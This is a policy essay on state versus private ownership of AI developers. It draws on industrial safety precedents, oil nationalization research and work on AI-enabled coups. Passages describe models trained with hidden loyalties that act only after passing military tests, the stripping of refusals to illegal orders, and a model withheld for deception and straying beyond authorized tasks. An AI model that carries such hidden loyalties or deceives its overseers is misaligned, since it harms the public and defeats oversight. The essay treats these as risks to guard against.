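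They expected public facilities to break the rules more often, partly because compliance is harder for public managers, who have to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes to pay for new equipment. Penalties are also less of a threat. A fine on a city waterworks falls on the residents whom the law is meant to protect, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply. Public agencies also have allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, lost a series of disputes over environmental law and its Tellico Dam, and then won an exemption from Congress.

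Konisky and Teodoro analysed Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. They allowed for size, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and the state in which each facility operated.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
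|---|---|
| Any violation of air rules in a year | 9 per cent more likely |
| Serious air violation in a year | 20 per cent more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14 per cent more |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 29 per cent more |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20 per cent less likely |

The gaps are modest. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. The largest gap, in testing and reporting, may be the most informative, because a missed test is usually the managers' fault, while poor source water can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

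The evidence on punishment is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals were less likely than private ones to be fined, but about as likely to receive some kind of sanction. Public water utilities were about three percentage points less likely to face formal action, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Konisky and Teodoro count the gap as support for their argument because their data cover nearly every facility. That is not a good reason, since chance also affects which violators a regulator pursues. When they added every other kind of large air polluter to the sample, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities had become too different to compare.

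A nationalized AI developer would probably be harder to regulate than a city waterworks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doesn't run the waterworks it inspects, and residents can read the results, whereas a secret national project might have no separate inspector. Konisky and Teodoro remark that the EPA could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business, and a regulator would have the same problem with the country's only frontier AI project.

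### Reactors under competition

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the unsold ones so that nationwide trends would not distort the result.

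Safety improved at the sold reactors. Fires, serious enforcement actions, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction became less frequent, and workers received less radiation. Another study, by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, found that the reactors also ran more, with output rising by 10 percentage points after the sales.

In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that a shutdown cost the new owners more than the old ones, who could charge prices based on their costs. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day offline loses a great deal of profit. Hausman adds that this incentive improves safety only if a strict regulator can shut down an unsafe plant, and that it may fail at a plant that is about to close anyway.

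Hausman's finding is fragile because accidents are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they excluded 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman replied in a short *Comment* (2019). Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that the sales made the reactors less safe, though data of this kind can't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe.

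The sales also provide little evidence about state ownership itself, because the sellers were mostly private companies with regulated prices, as *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) describes. The research therefore tests the effect of a stronger profit motive under a strong regulator. An AI company has a weaker financial reason to be careful than a reactor owner does, because an unsafe model can keep earning money until something goes badly wrong. If a regulator could take a faulty model off the market for months, the developer's incentives would be more like a reactor owner's.

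### Coal mines in China

Chinese coal mining seems at first to be strong evidence that state ownership is safer. During the 1990s, township and village mines, many of them owned by individuals, had almost ten times as many deaths per tonne of coal as state mines. *Regulating Death at Coalmines* reports that these small mines killed 4,000 to 5,000 people a year, about three-quarters of all coal mining deaths. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* gives a typical rate of about two deaths per million tonnes for state mines after 1980, and rates above 12 in some years for other mines.

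Ownership explains only part of this gap. Most of the individually owned mines had fewer than ten workers, and ventilation and gas monitors are much harder for a tiny mine to afford than for a large one. Many operated illegally, beyond the reach of inspectors. Deaths per tonne also exaggerate the difference in risk to each miner, because people digging by hand produce less coal.

China's state mines became more dangerous when the government pushed them to produce more. About 700 people a year died in them in the early and mid-1950s. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrial growth, coal output doubled in 1959 and rose another 37 per cent in 1960, while deaths reached 5,098 and then 6,036. Although no private owner stood to profit, local officials opened mines with little thought for safety because they were trying to meet political targets.

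Profit pressure also harmed safety at state mines, where managers faced much the same temptation as private owners to cut costs. After the government freed coal prices in the 1990s, these managers had to compete with cheap small mines, and they cut spending on safety. Between 1996 and 2000, state mines were supposed to invest 840 million yuan a year in one major safety programme, but they invested less than half of that.

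Stronger regulation made a bigger difference than ownership in both China and the United States. American coal companies, which are mostly private, had 0.03 deaths per million tonnes in 2004, about a hundredth of the Chinese rate. Easier geology explains some of the gap, since many American mines are on the surface. American mines had also become much safer over the twentieth century, especially after a 1977 law strengthened inspection. In China, the government set up a national mine safety inspectorate around 2000 and closed many small mines. By 2010 the death rate had fallen to 4.32 per million tonnes in non-state mines and was below one in state mines.

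Local governments in China were supposed to inspect the small mines, but many depended on the mines for tax revenue, and some officials secretly sat on the mines' boards. Inspectors with a financial interest in a mine let dangerous work continue, regardless of who owned it.

### An agency with two jobs

The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 Congress also asked it to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from the reactors' dangers.

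The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, conflicted. In the mid-1960s scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the commission that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the estimate, which became public only in 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about Maryland's Calvert Cliffs reactors that the commission had to take environmental harm seriously when it licensed a plant. The court said the commission's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

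Congress ended this arrangement in 1974. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell 1992) explains that one new agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over the development of nuclear power, and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over safety. According to Rothwell, a changing industry and a series of accidents still overwhelmed the new regulator's staff. In one of these accidents, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire in 1975 at Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant run by the federally owned TVA. A private utility ran Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979.

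The 1974 law left the nuclear weapons plants outside the new regulator's control. The Department of Energy ran them through contractors and also judged whether they were safe. At Hanford, the government stored about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, more than a third of which have probably leaked. In 2019 the department estimated that cleaning up the site would cost $323 billion to $677 billion.

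Outsiders had trouble forcing the government to obey its own laws. In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Ohio sued over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that a state could not fine the federal government for past violations of two pollution laws. Later that year, Congress allowed such fines for hazardous waste violations.

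The nuclear weapons plants are the closest precedent for a secret national AI project, and their safety record is poor. The government faced no commercial pressure and could have stopped work at any time, but it put bomb production first for decades and left the waste for later. Some of this reflects the standards of the time, since private chemical companies also dumped waste carelessly in the 1950s. But private companies had to worry about lawsuits and fines sooner than the weapons plants did.

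### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. The proposals draw on interviews with specialists in AI safety and policy, and on practices from other risky industries.

1. **Fast reporting.** Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the dispute to a panel through a representative who kept their names secret.
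2. **Power to pause.** Any technical employee could have a training run stopped at once by contacting a designated colleague. That colleague would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.
3. **A board with real authority.** Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid the training or internal use of a model.
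4. **Audit and risk estimates.** One team would look for weaknesses in the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It would follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or a threatened attack.
6. **Research on verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, for example through devices built into chips.
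7. **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over the work of building their successors.

The pause rules are the most demanding part. The technical teams would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. They would have to do this before starting a training run, after its main phase, before using the model internally and before giving it wider access. A large majority of the board, such as two-thirds, would have to accept each case. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to make a convincing case for very advanced models in time, so the project should expect to pause.

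Such a rule would be hard to keep in an arms race. The board is meant to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that fear of a rival could affect how much risk its members tolerate. A president who wanted the next model could also replace members or ask Congress to weaken the board. The existing board for the weapons plants, which Congress created in 1988, is a discouraging precedent because the Department of Energy has to answer the board's recommendations but need not follow them.

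### What private developers do now

Private developers already have weaker versions of several of these features. By 2025 the leading companies had safety frameworks that specified which abilities would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips. Hastings-Woodhouse found many of the companies' thresholds vague. OpenAI and Anthropic had also invited METR to test models, and Anthropic had a team assigned to find failures in the company's own safety methods.

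In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

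This is good evidence against the claim that a company under commercial pressure will release anything, but weaker evidence that voluntary standards are enough. OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, and a company closer to bankruptcy might have decided differently. The announcement also concerned release to customers, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints come earlier, because a model can cause harm while its developer is training it or using it internally.

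In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would move some decisions about AI development from companies to the government. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

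Sacks has a point about motive, since heavy testing rules burden a newcomer more than Anthropic. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is hard to explain by commercial advantage alone. Its basic design resembles nuclear regulation, under which private companies run reactors and a separate agency can shut them down. Wasil and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement in 2024, with government inspectors stationed at developers, regular staff interviews, a hotline for urgent warnings, and emergency drills.

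### What ownership itself would change

Most of the proposed safety features do not depend on who owns the developer.

| Feature | Private developers in 2026 | Possible without state ownership? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reporting | Partly, and mostly voluntary | Yes, by law |
| Power to pause | The company decides | Yes, as Amodei proposes |
| Board with authority | Company boards only | Yes, as a licensing agency |
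| Audit and risk estimates | Internal teams and invited testers | Yes, with resident inspectors |
| Geopolitics division | Outside their role | Yes, the government can do this itself |
| Research on verification | Outside their role | Yes, in a national laboratory |
| Limits on automated research | The company decides | Yes, through a required wait |

State ownership would make the biggest difference to the cost of pausing training. If Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments fell evenly over eight years, the company would still owe about $56 billion during a six-month pause. Sales of its existing models would cover part of that, but investors would press it to restart. A government that owned the company could afford to wait. A government could also pay a private developer's chip rent during a pause it ordered, which would cost far less than buying the company.

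Ownership would also give officials direct control over details that a general rule cannot anticipate, such as which researchers may use a half-trained model. They could act on a suspicion without having to defend it in court. This would be an advantage in an emergency that unfolds within hours, but only if the officials understand the work and want to be careful at that moment.

Under state ownership, the public would lose an outside inspector with power over the developer. A regulator can fine Anthropic or shut it down, and the judges, investors and rivals who watch the company have little reason to hide its failures. This advantage of private ownership shrinks as the government relies more on a developer. The NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model, and an agency that needs a model every day may not want another agency to switch it off. Konisky and Teodoro expect regulators to go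 easier on public agencies partly for this reason.

Evidence from other industries suggests that a strong, separate regulator matters more for safety than who the owner is. The comparisons are imperfect, because coal mines and waterworks cannot copy themselves or deceive an inspector. If Congress nationalized a developer, it would need to create a separate regulator in the same law. Civilian reactors had no separate regulator until twenty years after the 1954 Act, and the weapons plants had no safety board until 1988, when Congress created one that could only advise.

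## Who would control a state-owned AI developer?

The political scientist Paasha Mahdavi argues in *Power Grab* (2020) that rulers often nationalize their oil industries to stay in power. If rulers take over AI developers for the same reason, who gives a developer orders matters more than its safety record.

### Oil and staying in power

Mahdavi distinguishes owning an oil industry from operating it. Some governments set up a state oil company but let private companies keep producing the oil. In other countries the state company produces the oil itself and uses private firms only as contractors, if at all. Mahdavi calls this operational nationalization.

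Mahdavi expects weak rulers to take over oil production, because a ruler who fears losing power soon can then pump faster, spend the money on supporters, and leave neglected wells to a successor. They would usually do so after learning that another country has a better deal, and only if they have or can hire the skills to run production. A secure ruler would do better by leaving production to efficient private companies and asking for a larger share. Earlier scholars expected strong rulers to take over production, because they could better survive the disruption.

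Mahdavi's 2020 book covers 187 countries over 116 years and about 60 nationalizations. Its chapter *Why Nationalize?* combines these data with interviews of oil experts and finds that news of other countries' deals and a ruler's perceived chance of staying in power both affected the decision to nationalize. This changes Mahdavi's explanation of Iran and Saudi Arabia. The 2014 article stressed Iran's bad terms, and the book adds that the Saudi regime was strong enough to bargain and wait.

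Mahdavi also finds that authoritarian rulers who took over production kept power longer, although their countries produced less oil in the long run. If weak rulers are the ones who nationalize, they should have fallen sooner than the rest, so their longer rule is hard to attribute to differences that existed before nationalization.

The finding depends on how well Mahdavi can identify weak rulers, and his statistics use the regime's age as the indicator. John Duffield, who reviewed the book, calls this a very imperfect measure. By that measure, the Shah of Iran should have felt fairly safe in 1973, when he took control of production. Iraq also fits the finding poorly, because its rulers changed often before 1968, but the more stable Baathist regime that followed was the one that nationalized.

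Bauerle Danzman, in *Book Review Roundtable*, offers a different reason why weak rulers seize oil companies. A company has little reason to make concessions to a ruler who may be gone next year, so it refuses, and the ruler must either give in or take over. Weak rulers may therefore seize companies even if they would prefer a deal. Other reviewers point to foreign punishment, which drove Mossadegh from office, and to ideology, since a ruler may nationalize to avoid looking like a servant of foreigners.

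The Shah's case also shows that a ruler needs access to buyers as well as control of the wells. Western companies kept Iran from selling its oil freely on the open market, so his revenue was unstable, and he fell in 1979.

### Does the motive carry over?

The part of Mahdavi's argument about money fits AI badly for now. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would give the public half of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit. At the third-quarter rate, that would come to about $15 a year for each American, which is too little to buy an election.

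*Authoritarianism and Nationalizing Natural Resources* (Slaski 2021) asks whether its theory applies to other resources, other periods and leaders in democracies. An American president can't pay off rivals with company revenue, because Congress controls spending. But the distinction between owning a company and operating it still applies. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give a president some shares, while the power to direct its staff and retrain its models might be more useful to a ruler than money.

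Oil money buys the loyalty of officials and soldiers. Advanced AI might do their work, and then a ruler would not need their loyalty.

### Coups with few helpers

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed the vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

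Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than people across a broad range of work could remove this kind of check, even in an established democracy.

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI. They have always had to get some soldiers to join and the rest to stand aside. Plotters often need only a few units to join, which makes the danger from AI greater, because AI would have to replace only those units.

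Next, AI has to be able to do the helpers' work, which is the most doubtful step today. No army can fight without soldiers, and armies replace equipment slowly. A small group could cripple its opponents through hacking and surveillance, which need no robots. But holding a country afterwards takes physical force. The step becomes more plausible if armies automate quickly because they fear falling behind a rival.

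The AI must also obey the plotters. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A head of state could openly fill the government and army with systems that answer only to the head of state, or someone at a developer could train a model with a hidden loyalty that it acts on only after passing the army's tests. Developers can train models to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. A president who ordered a private developer to remove it under the Defense Production Act would face a difficult case in court, but if the president's appointees ran the developer, the president could simply tell them to do it.

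The AI might also not obey anyone. Coup plotters cannot have many people monitor their systems, because those people might object to the coup, so the plotters would have to trust the AI more than a careful developer would. This risk might deter sensible plotters, but reckless ones could still endanger everyone else.

Finally, a small group would need far better AI than its opponents to carry out a coup. The best models today are only about three months ahead of the free ones, which would give such a group little advantage. Davidson and colleagues worry that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow into a very large one.

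The argument needs every step to hold, and each one is uncertain. It still gives a clear way to compare arrangements, because the danger depends on who controls both a very capable model and the means of force.

| Who might try to seize power | What they would control | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The head of a private developer | The model, but no army | The government, rival developers, some staff |
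| A president who buys from private developers | The army and agencies, but not the training of the model | The developers, as well as officials and soldiers |
| A president with the only developer | Both | Officials, soldiers and staff whom AI has not yet replaced |

Courts and Congress could oppose all three, but they would be relying on the same officials.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson leaned against having a single project instead of several, mainly because they thought it would concentrate power. They thought its effects on security and the race with China were unclear.

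They expected that a single project would have no domestic rival, would leave people elsewhere with less access to advanced AI, and would be closely tied to the US government. Supporters of a single project have answers to each of these points.

A rival Chinese developer would do little to stop an American president from misusing an American model at home, and fear of China would make it easier to keep the American project secret.

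The government could promise to share the project's models widely, but a later government could break that promise, just as it could break a promise not to seize a company. Separate owners don't need such a promise to sell access, because they earn money from it.

Ties to the government might be an advantage, since the public elects a president but not a chief executive. Congress could concentrate its oversight on one organisation, whereas five developers have five sets of managers who might build a hidden loyalty into a model. If each set of managers is as likely to attempt this as the head of a single project, five developers are safer only if competition cuts each attempt's chance of success by more than four-fifths. Competition could do this if the army and the agencies bought from several developers and used one company's models to check another's. If they all relied on the same supplier,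 the other four developers would make little difference.

A single national project also removes independent developers that can refuse the government. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 because it had its own board, its own money and access to a court. A division of a government department would have had none of these. Hadshar has since warned about slower routes to concentrated power, such as growing inequality and a public that can no longer tell what is true. Several private developers could bring these about without a coup.

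### Fear of the state and fear of the owners

The public argument in 2026 was more about whom to trust than about coups. In June, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Senator Sanders's plan. He wrote that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency, state money that officials could trace, should fear a "Central Government AI" more. According to Fortune (2026), he also blamed the companies' chief executives for frightening the public, and joked that he could almost support the plan "as a stupidity tax".

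Sacks is right that a government using one AI system for its tax, welfare and police decisions would have great power over individuals. But he describes a "corporate-government fusion" that he says the country is "already sliding toward" without nationalization. China has moved far in that direction while its leading developers remain mostly in private hands. His warning is therefore as much about contracts and private pressure as about ownership.

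Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts this and rejects state control in every form, including "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He expects officials to favour certain companies, and companies to spend their effort on pleasing officials instead of customers. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it in the 1970s, concluded that it protected the existing airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

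Thierer also worries that officials could threaten free speech by pressing an AI company to change its models' output. He notes that the Trump administration has used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and thinks officials could use similar power over an AI company. The steel case is good evidence that a government will use a veto once it has one. His other example is that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage and late-night hosts' jokes. This is weaker support for a rule against government ownership, because the government owns none of those broadcasters.

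Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. He has a weaker answer to private concentration. He praises a market of many competing firms, but few companies can pay for frontier training, and their owners also decide what chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people will discuss.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who writes about national security from the left, considers the owners the greater danger. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and kept working at the company. Ackerman thinks that if the people building a technology believe this, the public should not leave it to them, and if they don't, they are committing fraud, though outsiders can't tell which is true.

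Ackerman also attacks a bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill 50. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not by itself make smaller harms legal. His broader complaint is stronger, because a company should not write the rule for when the state may stop it.

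Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing". He had set out the method a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. When the companies needed rescuing, the president would use the Defense Production Act to impose contract prices just short of confiscation. Ackerman conceded that the Act might not allow outright nationalization, and suggested that Congress restore the requisition power that lapsed in 1953. If the Supreme Court stood in the way, he would consider adding justices so that it would reverse its ruling in the steel seizure case.

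Ackerman wants to return power to the public, but he would do it through a president with wide emergency powers, a court that gives way, and a military in control of the data centres. Davidson and colleagues worry about nearly the same combination. Ackerman hopes socialists would use these powers, but any later president would inherit them.

Senator Bernie Sanders gives two reasons for public ownership. In an article quoted in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Nathan Sanders and Schneier, 2026), he asks whether "a handful of billionaires" should determine humanity's future. He also argues that companies built AI from everyone's books and other writing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, counters that taking half the companies' stock would violate the Takings Clause and give the government dangerous control over a vital industry.

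The two reasons support different policies. If the companies owe the public for using its writing, a tax or a share of profits would pay the debt. If the problem is that a few people make the decisions, the public needs votes, and Fortune (2026) reports that the senator's bill includes voting rights and seats on company boards. A fund with half the votes would come close to controlling every large developer, so who directs the fund would matter more than its size.

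Others on the left see this problem. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites can stay in control even under public ownership, and suggests that workers whom AI may replace are perhaps the largest group with a stake in it. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) takes a more favorable view of government equity stakes and argues that critics overlook their civic benefits.

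### Shares without votes

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) has one of the fuller designs for giving the public a stake in an AI developer without giving the government control of it. The state would hold its stake through a separate wealth fund, not through a ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any board seats would go to independent directors with a purely financial role. Rules on safety and content would come from general laws, so officials could not use the shares to influence what a model says.

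This would stop a minister from using a shareholder vote to replace a chief executive, but not from pressuring the company in other ways, as Trump did with Intel before the government owned any of its shares.

Kalash worries most about the opposite danger, that the state becomes too lenient with a company it partly owns. The size of the stake matters. If the public owned half of Anthropic at its late November price, a safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public about $81 billion. With a 5 per cent stake, it would cost about $8 billion. Kalash wants the law to rule out exemptions from competition and liability law, favoured treatment in contracts, and automatic rescue. But a government facing the collapse of a developer that its agencies relied on might change that law within a week.

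Nathan Sanders and Schneier's proposal would avoid some of this conflict. The government would tax the AI companies to fund a public AI service alongside them, without taking shares in them. Officials would still have an interest in the companies' profits, because the tax revenue would depend on them, but a later government would have no shares to turn into votes.

### Independent trustees

Trustees could hold the votes instead. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), the economist Peter Dorman proposes purpose trusts, which hold property to serve a stated aim rather than to enrich particular people. The clothing company Patagonia has worked this way since 2022, when its founder's family put all the voting shares in a trust and gave the other shares to a non-profit. Dorman likes the idea because separate trusts could run AI developers with different priorities.

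Trustees could refuse a president's order if the president could not dismiss them. Statutory protection from dismissal is less secure than it looks. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several agencies that Congress had made independent, and the Supreme Court let dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued. Trustees appointed by several bodies, such as Congress, the states and the courts, would be harder to replace all at once.

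Trustees can also lose a dispute with the people they oversee, as OpenAI's non-profit board did after it dismissed Sam Altman. And if nobody can remove the trustees, control has only moved from one small unelected group to another.

### Several developers

Having several developers with separate owners would do the most to prevent one group from having AI that nobody else can match. Five state companies that all answered to the same president would not count as separate. Some developers could belong to trusts, others to private investors, and one could be a public service of the kind Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier propose.

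Competition does less to keep a developer's refusal effective, because a government that wants a model without limits needs only one willing seller. When Anthropic refused work for the Pentagon, OpenAI took it. Limits on surveillance or on the use of AI against citizens therefore have to be set in law, which binds every seller and the government.

### Courts and Congress

Congress could write such limits. It would also set a state-owned developer's budget every year, which would give it leverage it lacks over a company with its own customers. Davidson and colleagues recommend further checks that would work under either state or private ownership. Outside experts would search models for hidden loyalties, developers would enforce rules against misuse, and several groups would have access to the strongest systems, so that no small circle could use them alone.

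Courts are slow, and they often defer to the military, as Anthropic's two lawsuits showed. Judges would be even less able to intervene if the developer were secret and no company existed to bring a lawsuit.

Courts also have no soldiers, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. If AI systems took over much of that work, enforcement of a judge's order would depend on how somebody had trained them. Congress could therefore reserve certain jobs for people, above all those with the power to arrest and use force, and give each of these people the right to refuse an illegal order. Such a law would make the work somewhat slower and more expensive, and generals would press for exceptions if a rival army automated faster.
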